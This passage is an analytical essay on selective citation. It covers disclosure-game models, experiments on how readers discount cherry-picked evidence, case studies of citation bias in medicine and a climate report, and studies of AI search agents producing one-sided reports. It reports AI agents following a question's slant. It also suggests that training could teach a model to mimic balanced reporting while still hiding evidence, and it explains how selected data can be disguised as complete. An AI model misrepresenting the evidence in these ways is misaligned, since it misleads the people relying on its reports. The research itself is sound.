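In the simplest case, the reader sees one measurement, equal to the true effect plus random error. If the arguer shows the highest of a hundred such measurements, it will usually be far too high. But a reader who knows there were a hundred can subtract the expected exaggeration, and the remaining error then depends on how much the exaggeration varies. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the highest of a hundred is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high, but it varies around that average by only about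 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a measurement picked at random. The cherry-picked result, once corrected, is therefore a better guide to the true effect than a single random measurement.

If errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the highest of a hundred results has a standard deviation about 1.28 times that of a single result, so selection leaves the reader less well informed. The Gumbel distribution is an intermediate case, in which choosing the highest result only shifts it up by a fixed amount. A reader who knows about the selection can subtract that amount and be exactly as well informed as without selection.

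The exact condition depends on F(x), the probability that an error is at most x. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a larger pool always helps the aware reader of a single result if −log F is log-concave, meaning that log(−log F) never curves upwards. If log(−log F) never curves downwards, a larger pool always hurts. As the pool grows without limit, the reader learns the truth completely if errors are normally distributed, but not if they are exponentially distributed.

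This favours one-sided evidence, but it relies on the reader knowing the size of the pool the arguer chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues add in a 2018 draft that uncertainty about the size tends to hurt the reader, though the picked sample can still serve the reader better than a random one. A long upper tail in the errors is also a problem. If a few badly flawed studies report enormous effects, an arguer looking for the largest effect will tend to find the worst study.

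Selecting evidence also has different effects when results come in a few fixed grades, such as when a study either finds harm or doesn't. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) uses balls marked A to D, drawn from an urn that is either red or yellow. The chance that a ball is an A is 45% if the urn is red and 10% if it is yellow. The sender wants the receiver to believe the urn is red and can show up to three balls.

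In this example, a moderate amount of selection helps the receiver, but a large amount makes the evidence nearly useless. With ten balls to choose from, a sender with the red urn can show three As about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for a sender with the yellow urn. Three As are then strong evidence for the red urn, and the receiver learns more than they would from three balls drawn at random. With fifty balls, a sender with the yellow urn can also show three As about 89% of the time, so the receiver learns very little from seeing them.

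### A selection that does not look selected

A list of only favourable results invites suspicion, and Gao shows why a clever sender would avoid one. In his model, the sender has a large dataset whose size the receiver doesn't know. The sender's best strategy is to drop observations until the rest look like the data that a better state of the world would naturally produce.

One of Gao's examples concerns a rain forecaster of unknown quality. A good forecaster's record would contain 60% correct dry forecasts, 20% correct rain forecasts, 10% false alarms and 10% missed rain. A bad forecaster's would contain 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. Suppose a bad forecaster has made 150 forecasts, with 60 correct dry forecasts, 30 correct rain forecasts, 45 false alarms and 15 misses. By deleting 35 false alarms, 10 correct rain forecasts and 5 misses, the forecaster can submit 100 forecasts, including 20 mistakes,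 that exactly match a good forecaster's record.

Nobody could detect the omission from the submitted data alone. Gao concludes that the receiver needs some prior idea of how much data the sender should have. If the receiver knows the amount, unravelling returns and withholding data no longer works. The more uncertain the receiver is about the amount, the more senders can gain by passing off selected data as all they have.

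The same method works with the sixty studies. If the substance is safe and six studies report harm, an AI could cite those six along with four of the 54 that found none. That six-to-four split is what we would expect from a random sample of ten if the substance were harmful. A reader who mistook the ten studies for a random sample would multiply six likelihood ratios of 6 by four of about 0.44, get roughly 1,800, and go from a 1% belief in harm to about 95%. The four contrary studies would make the report look balanced while weakening its argument very little. This is another reason to give the Grok authors little credit for citing many sources that agree with the IPCC.

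In Gao's model, selective reporting harms some senders as well as the reader. Senders with a bad case and a large dataset gain, while those with a good case and little data lose, because receivers suspect them of leaving evidence out even though they show everything. An AI that is right about a neglected question and has reported the only ten studies on it could lose in this way.

### Are real readers sceptical enough?

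Jin and colleagues had 324 people play the number game for 45 rounds each in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts for the higher numbers, reporting 4s and 5s over 90% of the time and 3s over 80%. But they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time, although full unravelling would require them to report every 2. They reported 1s 11% of the time.

Senders benefited from keeping quiet about a 2 because receivers guessed too high after silence. In sessions without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, which was higher than the average number senders were hiding. In a version with numbers up to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.4, while the true average was 2.6. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. In one group, they thought senders reported 2s about 28% of the time, when the real figure was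 43%, so they underestimated how likely a silent sender was to be hiding a lower number.

Raising the stakes tenfold did not noticeably reduce these losses. Receivers who were told the secret number after each round did better, and they hardly overguessed in the last fifteen rounds. Readers of AI reports seldom get that kind of feedback about what a report left out. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a related failure in a game where senders could disclose two attributes. Senders expected that disclosing only one would make receivers more suspicious, but it did not.

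These receivers at least saw a blank where a number could have been, whereas a report with a full reference list has no visible blank. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested a situation closer to that of the report's reader. Each of two bins held 50 balls, all red or all blue with equal chance, and a project was worth one point per red ball. A "researcher" chose one bin to show to an "evaluator", who accepted the project or kept a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. In half the rounds, the researcher chose blindly. In the others, the researcher had secretly seen one bin and could show it if it was red or switch to the other if it was blue. Researchers did this 83.9% of the time.

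If a bin chosen blindly is red, the project is worth 75 points on average, so an evaluator offered it for 70 should accept. If the researcher has peeked and always follows the strategy, the average is only 67 and the evaluator should refuse. The 18 evaluators who faced human researchers barely changed their behavior, accepting 51% of the time in the blind rounds and 46% in the others. Another 18 faced a computer that always followed the strategy, and their acceptance rate fell from 65% to 46%.

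The 46% is less damning than it looks. Human researchers sometimes strayed from the strategy, so a red bin shown by one of them was worth about 69 points, and accepting lost the evaluator little more than a point. Evaluators' responses to a blue bin shown by the computer are a better test. The computer would have shown a red bin if it had seen one, so both bins had to be blue and the project was worth nothing. Evaluators who could have kept 10 points instead still accepted it 37% of the time.

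When the researcher could peek, evaluators did better than in the blind rounds if the sure payment was 40 points and worse if it was 70. At 40 points, any project with one red bin was worth accepting, and an informed researcher was more likely to find that bin. The 70-point result is more relevant here because a case against a consensus usually has to meet a high standard. That result does not hold in general, though, since Di Tillio and colleagues' draft describes cases in which selection helps even an unsuspecting reader who leans strongly towards rejection.

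The urn experiment by Farina and colleagues is the closest match to an AI choosing its references, because it varied the size of the pool. The 414 participants, students at Columbia and New York University, each played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver. Senders could show either one or three balls, from a pool that held only that many, ten, or fifty. Receivers always knew the size of the pool.

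When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which is about right. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, they put it at 0.64. The right answer would have been almost exactly 0.50 if every sender had shown the best ball available, but some didn't, and based on the paper's regression, the best guess given their actual behaviour was about 0.55. So people discount picked evidence, and discount it more when the pool is larger, but they don't discount it enough. These receivers knew the size of the pool, which readers of an AI's report usually don't.

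Farina and colleagues found a minority of senders who refused to mislead. With the yellow urn, these senders often showed their worst balls, which earned them less. They made up 9% of senders who could show three balls out of ten, and 17% of those with fifty. The experiment also suggests that requiring a minimum number of sources would achieve little. Senders with fifty balls already showed nearly as many as they were allowed, because good ones were easy to find.

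### From a strategic sender to a trained model

The arithmetic depends only on how the studies were selected, so applying it to AI requires no assumption about motives. Readers need to discount evidence from an AI that faithfully reports a one-sided search as much as they would the same evidence from an advocate who deliberately left out opposing studies.

Assuming that omitted evidence is unfavourable is harder to justify when the arguer is an AI model. In these games the receiver knows which way the sender leans, but a model may lean towards its user, towards the mainstream view in its training text, or in no consistent direction. A reader can tell from the conclusion of a dissenting case which side the cited evidence favours, but not whether the model chose that evidence to fit the conclusion or reached the conclusion after reading everything. If the model did the latter, treating every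 omission as concealment would be a mistake.

The reader also doesn't know what evidence the model has. It may have read the contrary studies and left them out, or its searches may never have returned them. In the second case, it resembles Dye's sender who has no number to disclose. Its list is no more representative in that case, though the omission is more innocent.

The analogy is weakest on a point that unravelling depends on, which is that the sender loses something by staying silent. A sender with a 3 reports it because silence would lose money. A model that has finished its report loses nothing when a reader distrusts it, unless the reader's reaction is used in later training or the user asks again. Even then, the pressure may not produce full disclosure. If the people who rate a model's reports prefer those that mention a few contrary studies, training could teach the model to include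 a few, which would be Gao's imitation even though nobody planned it.

An AI has more room to present evidence than the journalists and lawyers whom economists usually have in mind. They are short of space or time, so their omissions are normal and prove little. An AI can easily attach a table of sixty results to its argument, so if it had those results and left them out, a reader can reasonably count that against its dissenting case. But the reader would still need some other way to find out whether there were sixty studies or two hundred.

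## What has selective citation done in human science?

Researchers have occasionally counted all the studies on a question and compared them with the ones authors chose to cite. In the best-known case, selective citation had helped build the accepted view, so anyone who pointed to the missing studies was arguing against that view.

### A belief about a muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis is a disease of skeletal muscle. By 2007, many specialists accepted that beta amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. At least 200 journal articles called this likely or established. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced how the belief had spread.

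He searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for every English-language paper that might discuss both muscle disease and beta amyloid or the molecules it comes from. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 made a statement about these molecules in patients' muscle. He recorded each statement and its references, 675 citations in all, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical of the belief. He also noted which papers had data from patients' muscle and which were reviews or experiments on animals or cells. In the resulting network, each paper is a point and each citation is a link from one paper to another.

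An algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages then picked out the ten most authoritative papers. All ten supported the belief, but only four had relevant patient data. Those four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Greenberg faults the four papers for not counting how many muscle fibres were affected.

Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the belief. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more, from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, reported that precursors of beta amyloid also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so finding them in these patients proves little.

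Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones, or about 50 for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Authors ignored the critical data, and Greenberg found no paper that disputed them. The laboratory that had produced some of these data cited other primary data on beta amyloid 104 times but never cited one of its own critical papers.

### Bias, amplification and invention

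Greenberg uses "citation bias" to mean systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. He distinguishes it from amplification, in which a belief grows through citations to papers that have no data on it. If a new paper cites a review, which cites an older review, which cites an experiment, that chain is one citation path. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Of all the paths, 95% went through four reviews by a single research group.

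He uses "invention" to mean creating facts through citation. One study found none of the precursor protein or beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as support for the belief. Another paper suggested that deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations for that claim were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

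A citation check would catch most of these inventions but not the citation bias. It would also miss much of the amplification, because a checker can confirm that a review says beta amyloid builds up in muscle without ever looking at the data.

Anyone arguing against the belief in 2007 would have faced some 200 articles supporting it. The dissenter's six papers would have looked obscure, since hardly anyone cited them and the field's reviews didn't mention them. But the dissenter would have had a strong case, because nearly all of the 200 articles repeated the same few findings. The number of papers that agree with a consensus is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how many independent sets of data they rely on. Selective citation is much less worrying when many groups have reached the same conclusion from separate data.

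Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true. When he simulated a network in which authors also cited the six critical papers, five of them became authorities alongside the supportive ones, which would have left the question open. A dissenter who cited only the critical papers would also have been cherry-picking. The question of what comes first in the disease remained open after his study. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation precedes degeneration.

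Selective citation can happen without dishonesty. Greenberg suggests that many authors may not have known about the critical papers, and that repeating the prevailing view made it easier to publish and win grants. He asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded grant proposals and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention.

### How common is citation bias?

Studying one belief about one disease can't show how common selective citation is. Gøtzsche's *Citation bias* describes what was probably the first measurement of it in clinical trials, which he published in 1987. He had collected trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. For each article, he compared the share of cited trials that favoured the new drug with the share among all the trials its authors could have known about. The references leaned towards favourable trials in 44 articles,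 leaned the other way in 22, and were neutral in 10.

Thirty years later, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, pooled the evidence from 52 studies of citation bias. Of these, 29 found bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. On average, articles with statistically significant results were cited 1.6 times as often as articles without them (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors said they had found support for their hypothesis were cited 2.7 times as often as others (2.0 to 3.7). Citation therefore seems to depend more on an article's conclusion than on its data. Gøtzsche points out that the review missed his 1987 paper, although three of the studies in the review cite it.

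These ratios are far smaller than the gap of more than twenty to one in Greenberg's network. If half the studies in a pool are positive, a ratio of 1.6 means about 62% of citations go to positive studies, and a ratio of 2.7 means about 73%. Citation bias of that size exaggerates the support for a claim but doesn't hide the contrary evidence. A dissenter who blames a consensus on citation bias needs to show that the bias in that field is large enough to matter.

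Duyx and colleagues found the clearest evidence of selective citation in biomedicine and the least in the natural sciences. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found that positive trials of the clot-dissolving drug tPA for stroke were cited more than three times as often as neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as negative ones. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol*, on a chemical used in plastics, found a ratio of only about 1.5. *Citation bias and other determinants of citation in biomedical research* (2021) found bias in four of six research areas. In psychology, *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* found it in eight of 126 meta-analyses, when chance alone would produce about six.

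An average can also hide differences within a field. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined reviews of whether fat-controlled diets help people who already have heart disease. Reviews that favoured the diets cited almost exclusively the trials that supported them, and left out the others without criticising them. Other reviews cited the trials much more evenly, and this difference seems to explain why the reviews disagreed.

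Some of the bias may arise because prestigious journals publish more statistically significant results and attract more citations. Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues (2013) found that studies with significant results received 2.14 times as many citations as others, but only 1.14 times as many after adjusting for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it. Gøtzsche objects to the adjustment because a significant result may be why the study got into the better journal. The cause hardly matters to a reader, because the references are equally skewed in both cases.

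A claim can be true even when citation is biased in its favour. Gøtzsche recounts a 1992 analysis in which Uffe Ravnskov found that authors cited trials supporting cholesterol-lowering treatment almost six times as often as other trials. The favoured conclusion turned out to be largely right when, two years later, a large Scandinavian trial found that a cholesterol-lowering statin cut deaths among heart patients by about 30%.

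### Studies that nobody can cite

When authors leave out a published paper, someone else can still search for it. Publication bias, in which a study's result affects whether it gets published, is harder to deal with because a literature search won't find a study that was never published. Researchers can sometimes find these studies by asking for them, and Gøtzsche wrote to drug manufacturers for unpublished trials.

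According to *Ten simple rules for good research practice*, positive studies were four times as likely as negative ones to be published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes how Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

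In the sixty-study example, suppose the substance is safe, and journals publish all six studies that found harm but only a quarter of the other 54, or about 14. A reader who assumed these twenty were the only studies would think that 30% of studies had found harm, when only 10% had. The published twenty would seem to favour safety by less than 2 to 1, although the full sixty favour it overwhelmingly. If authors also cite the studies that found harm 1.6 times as often as the others, about 41% of citations will be to studies that found harm.

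An AI that read every published paper and reported them all fairly would still pass on the bias in what gets published, whether it defended the consensus or attacked it. Published studies may also leave out results. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) identified three investigations in which trials were more likely to report an outcome fully if it was statistically significant.

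### When is leaving something out a fault?

*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) distinguishes random errors in citing, which it calls noise, from bias, which pushes in one direction. Both are patterns across many citations, but a single omission can also damage an argument when the missing study bears on the same question, is about as good as the studies cited, and would change the conclusion or how confident a reader should be in it.

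Greenberg's six papers meet all of these conditions. They were about the same molecules in the same disease, and several reported the counts that the supportive papers lacked. Citing them would have shown that an apparent fact was still an open question.

Quality is the easiest condition to abuse, because an author can always call unwelcome studies poor. A good safeguard is to ask whether the cited studies would pass the same standard. Gøtzsche's group examined 38 reviews that recommended physical methods, such as special bedding covers, against house dust mites for people with asthma. In 27 reviews the references leaned towards favourable trials, and in one they leaned the other way. The trial cited most often in reviews on the subject had seven patients per group, and Gøtzsche says its claimed benefit was an error. His own analysis had found that the methods do not work, so he has a stake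 in the dispute, but readers can see for themselves that seven patients per group is very few.

The test of whether omitted studies would change the conclusion applies to all of them together. In the sixty-study example, an author could defend leaving out any one of the 54 studies that found no harm, but not leaving out all 54.

Researchers can cite selectively without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recalls that her talks on children's language disorders used to cite three twin studies that all found a strong genetic component. For a year or two she failed to mention a fourth that did not, although she had collaborated with the researchers behind it and knew the result well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review. She later found a plausible explanation for the different result, but her audiences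 had still not been told about a relevant study.

### The Energy Department's climate report

The US Energy Department report that Carbon Brief fact-checked is a human-written dissent from expert consensus, and its critics set out their charges in unusual detail. Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned it from John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, and the department published it in July 2025. Within about a month, more than 85 scientists produced a reply of over 400 pages. *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) accuses the report of "selective citation of the scientific literature" and of cherry-picking data.

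In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026) defends the report by saying that it quotes the IPCC extensively and that its authors wanted to explain evidence that public discussions usually play down. That aim would be reasonable for a supplement to the IPCC's reports, but Wright's foreword, reproduced in *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025), says he asked for a summary of "the current state of climate science", and readers expect a summary to be representative. McKitrick also says that court conditions resulting from a lawsuit forbid the group to answer comments or publish a revision. The most detailed reply is therefore a post Curry wrote on her own blog the day the review appeared, after skimming it.

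The report stressed that the number of hurricanes reaching the US shows no trend. The reviewers agree, but say the report ignored evidence that hurricanes are growing more intense, strengthening faster and bringing more rain and coastal flooding. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) says she has since drafted a section on intensification, storm surge and rainfall, in effect accepting that they were relevant. She says they would not change the conclusion, because the records are short and natural variation is large. She may be right about some of these trends, but readers of the original report could not have judged that.

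The report cited the US Corn Belt as evidence that climate models overestimate warming. Dessler and Kopp reply that the region is less than 1% of the planet's area, and that across the Northern Hemisphere the models are as likely to underestimate warming as to overestimate it. Curry answers "Well yes" to the suggestion that the authors cherry-picked the region, and explains that it matters economically and that the models do poorly there. This is a good defence of a claim about farming in the Corn Belt, but the report was wrong to omit the results for the rest of the hemisphere when making a claim about climate models in general.

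The report said that US tide gauges, taken together, show "no obvious acceleration" in sea-level rise. The reviewers say it gave no statistical analysis and didn't discuss the extensive literature that finds acceleration. By their account, the global rate rose from about 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 inches a year in 2024, and US gauges show acceleration both as a group and at many individual sites. Curry responds by pointing to a new paper that found no statistically significant acceleration at about 95% of suitable locations worldwide.

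That is roughly what chance would produce if sea-level rise were not accelerating anywhere, so the paper is relevant. But weak tests would produce the same result, because the noise in a single gauge's record can easily hide a small acceleration. The report's claim was also about the gauges in aggregate. On the blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt (2025) called a tide-gauge paper by Voortman, apparently the same one, "methodologically poor". Whatever its quality, one new paper doesn't justify leaving the earlier literature out of the report.

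The reviewers also found that nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its own authors' work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's latest report on the physical science. Five people who have long published on these subjects would naturally cite themselves more than a team of hundreds would, so the higher rate is a reason to look for omissions but doesn't prove there are any.

The same test applies to the reviewers. In *Science is Not Team Sport*, Pielke says the two documents together show how not to assess science. Curry quotes his complaint that the review ignored all of his group's research, which the Energy Department report had cited accurately. Pielke works on extreme weather and emissions scenarios, which both documents cover, so his studies are relevant. Someone who has read both sets of studies would have to judge whether his would change the reviewers' conclusions.

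Dessler (2026) writes in *The Fix Is Still In* that one of the report's authors told him in the autumn of 2026 that a revised version exists. He wants an independent editor to check that it answers every criticism, because authors tend to dismiss objections that would force them to rewrite. Such a check is sensible, and would be as sensible for his own review, which its contributors organised and edited themselves.

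## How do AI systems come to build one-sided cases from true sources?

An AI system can leave out contrary studies unintentionally, as many human researchers do. A deep research agent reads only what its searches return, and each search depends on earlier ones, so a slight bias in the first searches can determine much of what it cites. A model can also build a one-sided case because someone told or trained it to persuade.

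### The wording of the question

An agent's first query usually reuses words from the user's question. If someone asks why renewable energy can't replace fossil fuels, the agent is likely to find pages that explain why it can't.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine public search and research systems on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of disputed issues. The paper's example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", leans towards one side. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the view implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

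By this definition, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the debate questions, compared with 63.1% for both YouChat and Perplexity, 80.1% for Gemini and 94.8% for Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode. GPT-5 with ordinary web search was one-sided on 69.7%, so longer research seems to have helped it somewhat. GPT-5's deep research was one-sided more than half the time even though it had the most accurate citations of the group and only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support in the sources it listed.

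The definition is crude, however. It counts a report with a hundred statements on one side and one on the other as balanced, and a report with only neutral statements as one-sided. Short answers also have less room for both sides. Copilot's answers averaged only about five statements relevant to the question, and Gemini's about three. Lack of room doesn't explain one-sidedness in GPT-5's deep research reports, which averaged more than 120 relevant statements.

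Balance is also the wrong goal when the evidence is lopsided. An accurate answer on whether smoking causes cancer might contain nothing on the other side. Reasonable people disagree on ProCon's questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often these systems cherry-pick when experts agree.

One comparison in *DeepTRACE* avoids this problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode about the same debate from opposite sides, and each time it gave a one-sided answer that matched the question's slant. Two opposite answers can't both represent the evidence fairly, whatever that evidence is.

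The wording of a question also affects how a model reads the evidence it has. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested models on patients' medical questions, changing the wording but not the evidence. The answers changed with the wording, most of all when the question was whether a treatment works. A balanced set of documents would therefore not fully protect an agent from a leading question.

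Companies have since replaced many of the models behind these 2025 figures, and newer studies measure different things. *Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for very complex questions, scores whether a report's certainty and mix of evidence match the real disagreement in a reference set built beforehand. This is a better target than one statement per side, although it depends on a fair reference set. The benchmark's scores can't be compared with *DeepTRACE*'s percentages, so they can't show whether one-sided answers have become rarer.

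The most recent tests examine the steps of a search separately and suggest that models now differ a great deal. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents, so that no model could know the answers from training. Ten models searched these worlds by keyword and chose which documents to open. In one test, each world had equal numbers of documents supporting the right answer and a wrong one. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check.

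With the wrong suggestion, accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Qwen3-Next. It fell by 15 to 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, so it is possible for search agents to be less easily misled.

The models that did worse went wrong at different steps. When the user suggested a guess, Luna's searches turned up a document against it 55.5 percentage points less often than when the user suggested nothing. Qwen3-Next's searches still found most of the contrary documents, but the model opened them 32.5 points less often. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened the contrary evidence but were still more likely to answer wrongly.

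Luna's result may simply come from how keyword search works. A keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so an agent that types in the user's guess will get pages about that guess. Xiao and Yu can't distinguish this effect from a real preference for confirming evidence. Either way, a report based on such a search could cite real documents for the wrong answer and never mention the others.

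### How early finds steer later searches

After the first query, the agent reads some results and uses them to write the next query, just as a good researcher would follow up a lead. The example of sixty studies of a safe substance, six of which report harm, shows how this can make the results increasingly one-sided. Suppose a neutral query is equally likely to return any of the sixty, so about 10% of its results report harm. The agent happens to read one of those six and adds the word "toxicity" to its next query. If that makes each harm study five times as likely to appear as each of the others, about 36% of the results will report harm. If the agent then searches for the specific injury it has read about, and this makes each harm study twenty times as likely to appear, the share rises to about 69%.

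Experiments confirm that AI agents tend to stick with the direction they choose early in a search. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 300 problems from each of three benchmarks and traced every failed search to the earliest point where the agent could no longer recover from its error. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, about 78% of failures began while the agent was still choosing a direction. The agent had followed one possibility before collecting enough evidence to compare it with others, and its later searches tended to reinforce that choice. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, only about 6% of failures began this way.

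Zhou and colleagues also ran the same agent five times on each question and measured how much its queries overlapped between runs, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). On BrowseComp, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA, it stayed above 0.54. So when a search could start in many places, the sources an agent finds depend partly on chance. Questions about a whole scientific literature are probably more like those in BrowseComp, so a second run could produce a different reference list and perhaps a different conclusion.

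To test a remedy, Zhou and colleagues had the agent list up to five possible directions, explore each one and compare the evidence before choosing. This raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 46.7% to 60% on a small version of BrowseComp. But running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the improvement came from using more than one chain of searches.

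An agent can also get stuck because of earlier steps in its search history. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps that either followed a dead end or went through irrelevant documents, then checked whether the agents moved to a more productive line. Qwen3-Next did so in every run when it had no history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant steps, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant steps, and MiniMax showed no difference.

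Telling the agent that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. Giving an agent notes from a previous investigation could therefore narrow its search even if someone else wrote them.

These tests used questions with one right answer, but a disputed literature has real studies on both sides. The same process could still affect which studies an agent reads. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), an audit of how agents select evidence, describes reports that summarise their sources faithfully but don't match the evidence as a whole.

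### What the agent opens and when it stops

Agents don't open everything a search returns, so the order of the results matters. In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, the first page of results had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The agent had only three steps for searching and reading. Putting the misleading document first, instead of the correct one, made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. The result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, was unclear because some responses were missing.

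When the models received the full text of all the evidence at once, the order of the documents had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Claude Opus 5's results when it had to open documents itself help explain why. With the misleading document listed first, it never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one, but it did so in 43% of the 142 runs where it opened no such document. It seems to have judged the evidence it read well, but the order influenced which documents it read.

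An agent that can open fifty pages should depend less on the order of results than one limited to three steps. But a real search can return thousands of results, and the search engine still has to rank them. If it favours frequently cited papers, human citation bias will influence what the agent reads before the agent makes any choices of its own.

The agent also has to decide when it has read enough. *DRNoise* (2026) tested what happens when an agent finds a ready-made answer. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent had to work out an answer, such as a date, a ranking or a total cost, by combining several records. One task required it to use safety certificates and delivery records to find the supplier that met two conditions. In every task, two separate sets of records led to the same correct answer, but no single record stated it. In half the runs, the collection also included one ordinary-looking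 document, such as a trade-magazine review, that stated a wrong answer.

Adding one false document cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96.3% to 26%. GPT-5.4 also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found a complete set of records in 16 of the 100 tasks, compared with 45 without the false document.

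In every task, GPT-5.4 found at least one record that supported the right answer, so lack of access to the truth doesn't explain its errors. When the researchers gave it all the records at the start, along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. In some runs, though, it gave the false answer after seeing records that refuted that answer, so stopping the search early explains only part of the failure.

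Telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it found raised its score from 12 correct answers to 28. More specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to 67. Those instructions were written for this kind of false document, so they may help less with other problems.

The misleading document in *DRNoise* was false, and a citation check against the records would have exposed it. But the agent stopped searching because the document contained a direct answer, and a true document can contain one too. A review article might accurately report ten trials and leave out twenty. An agent that accepts the review's conclusion and stops there would be making a one-sided claim from a real source that it describes correctly. Greenberg found something similar among human authors, who repeated a few reviews about muscle disease without going back to the data.

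Agents can also search for too long. Liu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, found that useful evidence often appears early, but agents tend to keep searching with little gain. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) adds that agents retrieve fewer new documents as they go on and increasingly return to ones they have already seen. A report based on two hundred searches may therefore draw on little more evidence than one based on twenty.

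Some systems retrieve a fixed number of documents and tell the model to answer from those, without letting it decide whether it has enough evidence. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), for example, uses a basic prompt that tells a model to answer a disputed policy question from a handful of documents, base every claim on them and not call them insufficient. A model that follows these instructions can't warn the reader if its documents all come from one side.

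### When supported claims conflict with the wider literature

Many tests of research agents check only whether each cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepFact* that this confuses support from one text with support from science as a whole, because the cited text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They count a claim as supported only if a source backs it and no equally credible source contradicts it.

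One of their examples is the claim that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. An older test set of scientific claims marks this as true, and the original study supports it. But more recent studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Anyone who checked the claim only against the original study would miss these later findings.

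In another example, an AI-written report on scheduling construction projects called reinforcement learning the most promising approach for changing conditions. An expert marked the claim inconclusive because recent reviews still treat other methods as among the best and few studies compare the methods directly. The report could have cited real successes of reinforcement learning without showing that it beats the alternatives.

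Huang and colleagues list typical errors, including leaving out counterevidence that was easy to find and citing a positive trial while ignoring a meta-analysis that found no effect. They don't say how often either happens. In their test set, 27% of the unaltered claims lacked support, but this figure covers every kind of error, including invented sources and wrong numbers. They also deliberately chose important claims and ones that an automatic checker had flagged, so the rate for a whole report is probably lower.

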